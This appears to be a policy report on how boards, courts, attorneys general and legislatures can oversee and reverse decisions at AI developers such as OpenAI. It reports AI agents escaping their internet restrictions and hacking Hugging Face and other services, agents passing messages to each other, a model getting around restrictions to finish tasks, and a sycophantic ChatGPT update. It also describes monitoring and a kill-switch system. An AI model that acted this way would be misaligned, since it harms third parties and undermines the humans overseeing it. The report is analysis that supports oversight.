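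Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. The two delays that the SSC's chair later described under oath are some evidence against his claim.

### California's rights under the memorandum

The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI also gives the state some continuing rights. Under paragraph 18, members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. If the quarterly meetings were held on schedule, at least two took place between the restructuring and the attack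 on Hugging Face. It isn't publicly known whether anyone from OpenAI mentioned the agents' unauthorized internet access.

Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice of changes to the PBC's control, mission or appointment rules, and of moving either headquarters out of California. Suppose the nonprofit plans to give up its sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It sends a notice on March 1 but leaves out an important side agreement. Under paragraph 20, an incomplete notice doesn't start the 21 days. If the nonprofit supplies the missing document on March 8, it can consent to the change on March 29 at the earliest. In the meantime, the attorney general can hire experts to examine the change, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs.

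The attorney general receives notice but has no veto, so if the experts find a serious problem and OpenAI won't back down, the attorney general still has to persuade a judge. Paragraph 24 makes this a little easier because both sides have agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco will resolve disputes under the memorandum. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so the court would decide the remedy.

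The notice rules also don't cover ordinary business decisions, however large. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the restructuring, describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. The list in paragraph 19 doesn't include purchases like this or the release of a dangerous model. Paragraph 20 provides paid experts only for changes on that list, so California can't use it to have the nonprofit pay for an investigation of a safety incident.

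The same critics conclude that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, since only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the PBC's board. The memorandum gives the Foundation a right to ask for the PBC's employees but doesn't oblige it to, so the critics go too far when they say it requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. A court would be unlikely to enforce a staffing duty that isn't in the text.

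California might be able to reopen the restructuring. The attorney general's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate information and left out no material facts. The memorandum stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it. If the state found that executives had misled it, it could argue that the promise no longer applied. Even then, I would not expect a judge to dismantle a company in which investors have since put many billions of dollars, unless there was evidence of serious deception.

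### State investigations and lawsuits in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, attorneys general relied mostly on their general powers. Fifteen wrote to Altman demanding that OpenAI keep all its records of the incident and halt its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. The letter had no legal force, but Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed it with a legally binding subpoena.

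In one of the 16 requests in its subpoena, Alabama asks OpenAI to identify everyone who has raised a safety concern about any model test, with no date limit, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports. Investigators could use the list to find witnesses whose warnings never reached the directors. But employees who raised a concern in confidence may not want their names in a government file, and others may keep quiet to stay off the list.

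California announced a formal investigation in September. On October 1 it served a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Its lawsuit of November 16 accuses the Foundation and the PBC of creating a public nuisance. Such a claim concerns harm to the public, so California doesn't have to prove that any director breached a duty to the company. If the court agrees, it can order the defendants to stop the harmful activity and fix its causes.

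Delaware has gone less far. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on November 2 that the state had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after it approved the restructuring. The state does not appear to have sued. The inquiry could still matter a great deal, because Delaware's attorney general also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries and could ask whether the Foundation's directors supervised the PBC at all.

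Other cases concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and a coalition of 42 attorneys general served a subpoena the same month, according to Lyn (2026) in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October under its consumer protection law, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). That law allows injunctions and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. By naming Altman, both states seek to hold the chief executive responsible, which OpenAI's directors have not publicly tried to do since 2023.

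A subpoena can obtain records that executives never showed their directors, but investigations are slow. California sued 128 days after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. By then, the suit could lead to penalties or new rules but couldn't prevent the damage.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, argued in a federal court in California that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning the organization into a profitable business. He asked the court to unwind the restructuring, restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organization, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). He also sought $150 billion for a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial.

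Musk had earlier asked for a preliminary injunction to block the conversion until the court decided the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025. She called the request "extraordinary and rarely granted" because it sought the final result on a thin record and without a trial, according to Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). A preliminary injunction generally requires the plaintiff to show that he is likely to win. The judge thought it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

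The judge denied Musk's request for an injunction but offered an early trial. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, read her opinion as leaving a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan unresolved, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

Gonzalez Rogers's refusal in March 2025 was reasonable on the evidence she had, but it made a later reversal much harder. The restructuring was only a plan at that point. When the trial began almost 14 months later, OpenAI had completed it with the agreement of two attorneys general, and the company was worth $852 billion. Unwinding it would have affected investors and employees who had relied on the new structure. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes her as very reluctant to undo the work of public officials.

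Judge Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a phase on liability and a phase on remedies, and the jury only advised her. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, that finding ended their work, so they never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped them. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The result leaves the restructuring in place, but no court has ruled that it was proper.

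Musk normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending. On May 19 he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the charitable trust claims so that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis written after August 10, says she had not granted this and he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. In July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the entire dispute. Even if Musk wins an appeal on timing, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's leaders did anything wrong before it could consider removing them.

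### How time limits restrict correction

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Each period generally starts when a plaintiff knew, or should have known, of the wrong. Musk sued in August 2024, so his trust claim was in time only if its period started in August 2021 or later, and his unjust enrichment claim only if its period started in August 2022 or later. He testified that he understood what OpenAI had become only in 2022, when it was preparing to accept $10 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI had opened its for-profit division in 2019, and the jury did not accept his 2022 date.

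Time limits on lawsuits let people make plans without worrying that a court will cancel an old deal, but they work badly when a company changes gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little harm to point to, and one who waited until the harm was obvious risked suing too late.

Attorneys general have more time to sue than shareholders. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, so a decision from 2019 would remain open to challenge until 2029. Shareholders who sue over a breach of duty in Delaware usually have about three years, though a court may extend this if the wrongdoers hid what they did. A board can reverse its own company's decision without a lawsuit and has no such deadline.

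### Suing directors for failed oversight

Shareholders can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. The main claim for failed oversight comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. The court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about legal compliance. It also said that this kind of claim is possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

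Courts later settled on two ways to prove such a claim. The plaintiff can show that the directors completely failed to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and most company charters protect directors from paying damages for it.

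*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what a successful claim can look like. A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee and set aside no regular time to discuss the subject. Its minutes did not show that the warnings had reached the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food. The parties later settled for $60 million.

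An AI developer whose board never discussed the safety of its models would be in a similar position. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees and reporting rules, which makes the first kind of claim difficult even if the committees do little. The second kind would require evidence that directors saw a clear warning and deliberately did nothing. The on-call staff's advice in June 2026 not to stop the evaluation wouldn't prove this, since there is no public evidence that any director knew of it.

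In 2023, a Delaware court ruled in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. An officer's duty normally covers only the part of the business they run, and includes reporting serious warnings to their superiors or the board. At an AI developer, that duty could apply to the head of security or of safety testing. Plaintiffs would have to prove bad faith, so an officer who honestly misjudged an alert would probably not be liable. Five weeks after its ruling on officers, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem when they learned of it.

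Most oversight claims fail before anyone testifies. These are derivative claims, which belong to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue them. A shareholder who wants to sue without the board's agreement has to show, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors couldn't judge the claim impartially. Shareholders usually argue that the directors face a real risk of liability themselves, which requires facts that suggest bad faith.

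Even a successful shareholder suit rarely undoes the decision. Directors or their insurers pay the company, and the model stays on sale unless the board withdraws it. The damages depend on the company's losses rather than the public's. If a carelessly released model earned $500 million and caused $2 billion of damage to hospitals that never sued, the company might have no loss to recover. The *Caremark* case ended in a settlement that changed the company's compliance rules but paid it no money.

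California's SB 53 may make shareholder suits against directors somewhat easier. Delaware courts are more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring violations of the law than for accepting business risks. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so some poor safety decisions that used to count as business risks could now count as legal violations.

### Getting the company's records

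A shareholder needs specific facts before suing, and gets many of them by asking to inspect the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law. Judges used to have more freedom to order a company to hand over emails when its formal records didn't answer the question. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to a list that includes:

- the charter, the bylaws and recent annual financial statements
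- minutes of board and committee meetings
- materials that the board or its committees received in connection with their decisions
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

The shareholder must have a proper purpose, describe that purpose and the records in reasonable detail, and ask only for records specifically related to the purpose. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce an equivalent. To get any other records, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential.

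The new rules would probably not have prevented the suit against Blue Bell's directors, because the minutes showed what the board had failed to discuss. The rules are a bigger obstacle when executives don't tell the board about a problem. At OpenAI, the important evidence about May and June 2026 would be in staff messages and incident logs, which shareholders can't normally inspect but an attorney general can subpoena.

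### Enforcing a public benefit purpose

At Anthropic, a shareholder needs only $2 million worth of shares to sue the directors over how they balance profit against other interests. A safety charity could therefore buy enough shares to sue, but to sue on the company's behalf, it would need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision.

Shareholders of an unlisted PBC need 2% of its shares to sue the directors. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is roughly $17 billion worth of shares. Shareholders can combine their stakes, but only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few large investors could easily reach the threshold. The Foundation could replace the directors instead of suing them, and the others invested to make money. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold will fall to $2 million worth of shares.

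The main remedy would be an injunction, such as an order to reconsider a release. Under Delaware law, getting the balance wrong is not in itself bad faith or disloyalty by disinterested directors unless the company's charter provides otherwise, so a charter can protect them from damages. A plaintiff would also have to overcome the lenient standard the court applied in the MPower case. A hospital that suffered losses because of a badly tested model could sue only for its own damages.

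## Which decisions can still be undone

A court or a board can only order what is still possible. OpenAI can take a model off its own computers in about a day, but it can't take back a research paper that competitors have already read. The decisions below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to undo, and the times assume that staff obey the court or board.

| Decision | How to reverse it | Time needed | What remains |
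| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model | Stop the run, and delete the model or return to a saved copy | Seconds to hours | Money spent, and anything the model did to outside systems |
| Using a model inside the company | Cut off access for staff and agents | Seconds to hours | Code and research that the model produced |
| Offering a model from the company's computers | Restore the previous version or close access | About a day | Harm to users and others in the meantime |
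| Dismissing someone | Offer the job back | Days, if the person wants it | Lost trust, and colleagues who have left |
| Signing a long-term computing contract | Negotiate an exit or resell the capacity | Months | Fees, damages or unused chips |
| Publishing a method | Withdraw the paper | Minutes, for the official copy | Readers' knowledge |
| Releasing a model's weights | Remove the download | Minutes, for the official copy | Every copy that others have made |

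### Models on the company's own computers

The best documented withdrawal of a released model is OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

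OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

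The rollback couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice. If someone quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT had called it a brave idea, Tuesday's rollback didn't restore the job. But the quick change on Sunday night probably spared many users two more days of bad advice. A board in the same position should ask for whatever partial fix is available within hours rather than wait for the full withdrawal.

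In this account, OpenAI uses "we" for every decision and never mentions a board or committee. Executives or their staff apparently ordered the rollback themselves. The rollback shows that OpenAI can withdraw a model quickly when management wants to, but not that directors could make management withdraw one.

In August 2025 OpenAI reversed a decision to remove a model. It launched GPT-5 on August 7 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu the same day. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and complained. Sam Altman said the next day that Plus subscribers could keep using it, and within a week it was back on the menu for all paying users. Altman announced the reversal, and there is no public record of a board ordering it.

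Restoring GPT-4o was easy because OpenAI still had the weights and was running the model for software developers. OpenAI had removed it to simplify the product, not because it was dangerous, so it gave up little by bringing the model back. A board that withdraws a popular model for safety reasons could face the same complaints and would have to resist them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice.

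Business customers make a withdrawal harder, because they can't switch models overnight and may have a contractual right to notice or damages.

### Training runs

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can stop a run and later continue from the last copy. The main cost of stopping is that expensive chips sit idle.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job separately to decide whether that job could restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

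The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. Pausing training did not undo the agents' attacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had hacked four unnamed services besides Hugging Face.

The second pause began after September 20, when OpenAI found that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent had reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped their use with tools. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that training resumed on October 1 without live internet access. The agents now practice browsing on stored copies of web pages.

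As far as the public record shows, executives ordered both pauses, and no published account of either mentions an order from a board or the SSC. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said the summer pause kept the company's commitment to step in when models advance faster than its ability to make them safe.

### The 35-second halt

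The September incident also exposed a problem with carrying out a stop order. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent's activity, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped."

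In November OpenAI announced a system to fix this. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job gets an ID number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
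3. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room the number. Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses all its later requests.

The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time so that it does not have to check them for every request. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses permission, so a fault stops the research without disabling the safeguard. The shutdown does not depend on the agent's own code, which is sensible because researchers change that code all the time and a capable agent might interfere with it.

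The 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours, because the 35 seconds start once someone has decided to stop the job, while the two and a half hours included the time staff spent unsure whether to stop it. Control Room can't shorten that debate, but it makes stopping first and arguing afterward less disruptive, since staff can restart a job that turns out to be harmless.

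It isn't clear whether the SSC could order a halt through Control Room directly or would have to ask executives. The system also covers only research, though Raj notes that OpenAI already had other ways to take down the models it offers to the public.

### Models in use inside the company

OpenAI has also withdrawn a model that only its own staff were using. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and was built to work on its own for long periods. It also got around restrictions to finish its tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* recounts that OpenAI took the model offline while building new safeguards. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it a "well loved system" and said losing it slowed the company's own work. The published discussion credits the company as a whole and doesn't identify who gave the order.

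A developer can cut off an internal model quickly, but the work the model has already done remains. If a model has written code for six months and staff then discover that it sometimes disables security checks, someone has to review all of that code. Some of it may be in the systems that train the next model. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly told Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't eliminate the risks.

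Anthropic also said that it had postponed a stage of pretraining, the first phase of training, to improve security. Chief executive Dario Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This is the easiest kind of decision to change, because a run that hasn't started has no effects to reverse. Here too, the chief executive announced the decision, and no board order is on record.

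### Jobs and computing contracts

A company can quickly offer a dismissed employee the job back, as OpenAI's board did when it reinstated Altman within days. An ordinary researcher has less bargaining power than Altman and may have joined a competitor by the time anyone reviews the dismissal. Even if the researcher returns, colleagues who concluded that it was unsafe to speak up may stay quiet.

Computing contracts are slower to undo because suppliers build data centers and order chips years ahead. The customer often has to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. Suppose a developer signs a three-year contract at $2 billion a year, and its board wants to leave after the first year. If the exit fee is 40% of the remaining $4 billion, the developer pays $1.6 billion to leave and avoids paying the other $2.4 billion. The board could also keep the contract and rent the chips to someone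 else.

A contract like this can also make other decisions harder to reverse. At $2 billion a year, a two-week training pause leaves about $77 million of computing time unused, which gives executives a reason to keep training. Directors should realize that approving the contract makes every later pause more expensive.

### Weights and published methods

A developer that releases a model's weights for download loses control of the copies. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2, then took it down about a day later because it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and reposted them, 404 Media reported, so the team could still run the test but could not withdraw the model.

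Marketing AI Institute quotes the commentator Roetzer as saying that OpenAI couldn't have rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o if the model had been open.

After a release, some measures can repair or reduce the harm, but they can't reverse the release. The developer can publish a corrected version, which many honest users will adopt, and warn the people whom the old one puts at risk. It can also withdraw the license, though this won't stop criminals. The largest models need costly hardware, which limits who can run a copy.

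A published method can't be taken back either. In 2017, researchers at Google published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. Google would have gained nothing by retracting the paper a year later. A patent can restrict commercial use of a method, but it can't stop anyone from understanding the method, and the patent itself has to describe it publicly.

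### How much a delay costs

The value of a withdrawal depends on how much harm is still to come. As an **illustration**, suppose a released model does the same amount of harm every day for 30 days. The board learns of the problem on day 7 and meets on day 10, and the withdrawal takes effect at the end of day 11. The harm from the remaining 19 days never happens:

$$\frac{30-11}{30}=\frac{19}{30}\approx 63\%$$

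If outsiders copied the model's weights on day 1, the board can still meet and order the decision reversed, but this prevents almost none of the harm.

For the hosted model, each day saved at any point in the process adds about 3 percentage points to the share avoided. If the directors had met on the day they learned of the problem, with the withdrawal still taking effect a day later, they would have avoided 73%. If they had learned on day 1 and still taken three days to meet, they would have avoided 83%. In this example, faster reporting could help more than faster meetings.

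Harm is seldom spread so evenly. If 80% of it occurs in the first ten days and the rest is spread over the next twenty, the same withdrawal avoids only 19% of the harm. Attacks by AI agents can be as fast as the one on Hugging Face, so staff or software must be able to stop them without waiting for a board.

Early detection also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity it covers.

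### Approval before the decision

More control has to come before a decision when a later order can undo less of it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a flaw that would do $10 billion of harm over the same 30 days. A review before release would certainly find the flaw but would delay the launch, costing $100 million.

If the developer releases the weights without a review, the expected harm is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. If it hosts the model and withdraws it at the end of day 11, the expected harm is 11/30 of that, or about $73 million. So the review is worth its cost before releasing the weights but not before hosting the model.

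In practice, nobody knows that the chance is 2%, and no review finds every flaw. The company also pays for the delay, while much of the harm falls on other people. Executives who consider only the company's own costs will therefore skip some reviews that are worthwhile for society, which is a good reason to give irreversible decisions to someone else.

OpenAI already applies part of this reasoning in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which it prepares in advance for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable." These criteria concern the harm a model could do, not whether the company can reverse its own decision. A model could pose dangers too modest to meet the criteria and still be impossible to recall once its weights are public.

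A developer could apply the principle by requiring the board's approval before it releases weights, publishes a method with dangerous uses or signs a very large computing contract. Executives could decide on their own about hosted models and training runs below a set level of danger, as long as they report promptly to someone with the authority to stop them. For the most capable models, even a training run may need prior approval, because an agent can do permanent damage outside the company before anyone stops it. OpenAI's planned evidence requirements for training runs would move partway toward such approval.

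Developers can also make decisions easier to undo. They can host a model for three months before releasing its weights, offer an update to volunteers first, keep the previous version ready to run, or negotiate an exit clause in a computing contract. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it planned to let some users opt in to early tests of certain updates. Such tests should be less burdensome than a long review, and they can reveal problems that appear only when many people use a model.

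### What prior approval costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. OpenAI said in late September 2026 that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Meanwhile, customers went without a better model, and OpenAI was competing fiercely with Anthropic. The delays that the SSC requested presumably had similar drawbacks.

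Reviewers will also block some releases that would have been fine. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

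That policy would have prevented the sycophancy episode, but testers' impressions are often wrong. Suppose OpenAI prepares 200 updates and 10 of them are bad. If testers feel uneasy about 8 of the bad ones and about 10% of the 190 good ones, they will block 27 updates, 19 of them harmless. This may be acceptable if each block adds only a week of testing, but it would be much harder to accept if each added two months.

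Wrongly blocked releases are also hard to recognize. The GPT-4o update was plainly a mistake because millions of people used it and could see the problem, but OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have caused serious trouble. Reviewers therefore get blamed much more often for approving bad models than for stopping good ones, which may make them too cautious. A board could partly correct for this by letting a small group of users try some blocked models under close monitoring, as long as the company hosts the models and can switch them off.

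## How legislatures correct executive agents, and how boards compare

Legislatures had to choose between approving decisions in advance and correcting them later long before AI developers did. No parliament can set the limit for every pollutant or decide every deportation, so it passes laws that delegate such decisions, within bounds, to a president, a minister or an agency. These officials usually know the subject better than the legislators do, and they may want something different, much as a chief executive may want to release a model sooner than the directors do.

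A board can reverse an executive's decision by a simple majority, while the US Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to reverse a decision that the president wants to keep. But members of Congress are better placed to use their power, because they have their own staff and sources of information, and they keep their seats even if large numbers of executive branch employees threaten to quit.

### Inspections and complaints

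Legislators can look for problems or wait for someone to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls the first approach "police patrol" oversight and the second "fire alarm" oversight. In a police patrol, a committee examines a sample of an agency's decisions, whether or not anyone has objected. In a fire alarm system, the legislature gives outsiders ways to notice and challenge bad decisions, such as the right to see records, comment on draft rules or sue. It then steps in when they complain.

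McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress did little patrolling because alarms suit legislators better, not because it neglected oversight, as many scholars had thought. Legislators on patrol spend hours on decisions that bother nobody. With an alarm, the people affected do most of the searching, and the legislator who fixes their problem gets the credit. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) uses "fire alarm" more narrowly, for oversight after something has gone badly wrong in the executive branch, but a good alarm should go off earlier.

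An alarm works only if somebody notices the harm, as a pensioner notices a missing payment. Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed its agents leaving each other messages in May 2026. To oversee internal tests, a board therefore needs patrols, or alarms that employees can set off.

Someone also has to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that procedures reduce the need for legislators to intervene after the fact but don't remove it, and that the procedures sometimes work only because a legislator steps in. They add that scholars know much less about when individual legislators choose to intervene.

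Scholars have long disagreed about how much control this gives a legislature. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two camps. One expects officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other expects oversight to prevent this. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, gives the second camp some support, finding that oversight hearings have a sizable effect on what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to hold them. A hearing can't cancel an agency's decision, but the officials who testify know that Congress also decides their budget.

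### Why legislators can't simply restore the old bargain

Even if an alarm alerts Congress at once that an agency has departed from the law's purpose, Congress may be unable to correct the agency. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) showed why with a model in which the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to any new law. The model leaves out veto overrides.

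In an example with invented numbers, a country has no limits on a pollutant. The president wants to cut emissions by 20%, the Senate by 50% and the House by 80%, and each prefers the outcome closest to its own target. They compromise on a law meant to cut emissions by 35%.

- **The agency cuts emissions by 50%.** The president wants to return to 35%, but the Senate and the House like the new result better, so nothing happens.
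- **The agency cuts them by 25%.** The House and the Senate want to return to 35%. The president is happier with 25% and vetoes the bill.
- **The agency cuts them by only 10%.** Now all three want a correction. But the president would rather keep 10% than accept anything above 30%, so the new law will land somewhere between 20% and 30%, short of the original deal.

The agency can therefore choose anything between 20% and 80% without being overruled, even though everybody can see what it has done. Its choice changes the starting point for the next negotiation, which breaks up the coalition that passed the law. The longer the policy lasts, the more supporters it gains, such as factories that have already bought equipment to comply.

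McCubbins and colleagues use the Clean Air Act as an example. After Congress rewrote the act in 1970, courts required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep clean areas from becoming significantly more polluted. The researchers conclude that Congress and the president could not restore their original policy. In 1977 Congress instead changed the procedures for future decisions, requiring the agency to keep a fuller written record and state its intentions more clearly.

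This fits the same three scholars' 1987 argument that legislators use procedures to steer an agency before it decides, often without having to watch it, because punishment after the fact is so unreliable. Some procedures determine whose information counts. For example, a drug company had to prove a new medicine was safe before selling it, while a regulator who wanted to ban a chemical had to prove it was dangerous. Uncertain evidence would therefore keep the drug off the market but leave the chemical on it.

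Other procedures slow the agency down. Under the most formal kind of US rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, collect comments, hold a hearing where opponents can question witnesses, and justify its choice with a written record. These steps give anyone who would lose from the change time to warn a legislator while the old policy is still in force.

Procedures don't always help the people legislators meant them to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. The 1989 model also assumes that the agency and the politicians deal with each other only once. An agency head who needs a budget every year has more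 reason to comply than the model implies.

### The legislative veto

For about fifty years, Congress had an easy way to reverse executive decisions. Many laws gave the executive a power but let Congress cancel particular uses of it without the president's signature. Depending on the law, this took a vote of both chambers, one chamber, or even a committee. President Herbert Hoover proposed a similar arrangement in 1929, when he asked for authority to reorganize the government.

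Congress had put this "legislative veto" into nearly 200 statutes, according to Justice Byron White's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). White thought presidents accepted the veto in exchange for broad powers. Congress rejected 23 of the 115 reorganization plans that presidents submitted, and it blocked 65 of the hundreds of spending delays they proposed under a 1974 law. No AI developer's board has a public record of reversals remotely like this.

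The case that ended the legislative veto also shows how badly an overseer can use that power. Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, had overstayed a US student visa. In June 1974 an immigration judge let him stay because deportation would have caused him extreme hardship. Either chamber of Congress could overturn that decision until December 19, 1975.

A week before the deadline, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people. The House passed it four days later without a debate, a recorded vote or a printed text for members to read. Members had little information beyond Eilberg's statement that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and believed these six people didn't meet the requirements. A year earlier, Eilberg had told a colleague that a similar resolution did not contradict the attorney general's decision, although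 it overturned that decision. Eilberg therefore had nearly all the real authority over Chadha's case, even though the House had the formal authority.

The Supreme Court struck down the House's power by a vote of 7–2. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House's vote had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, which made it legislation. Legislation has to pass both chambers and go to the president, who can veto it. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for the narrower reason that the House had acted like a court without giving Chadha a lawyer or a hearing. White answered that Congress would now have to write impossibly detailed laws or surrender decisions to the executive.

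He overstated the dilemma, since Congress kept its budget powers and can still repeal the laws it delegates under. But the ruling made reversal much harder. A majority of one chamber had often been enough to reverse a decision, whereas afterward a president who objected could keep it in place with the support of just over a third of either chamber.

### The Congressional Review Act

In 1996 Congress created a substitute that complies with the ruling. Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), agencies must send new rules to Congress. Congress can then pass a disapproval resolution, a vote that cancels a specific executive act without setting a new policy. For a limited time, the Senate can pass one by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. If the president signs it, the rule is void, and the agency can't issue another in "substantially the same form" unless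 a new law allows it.

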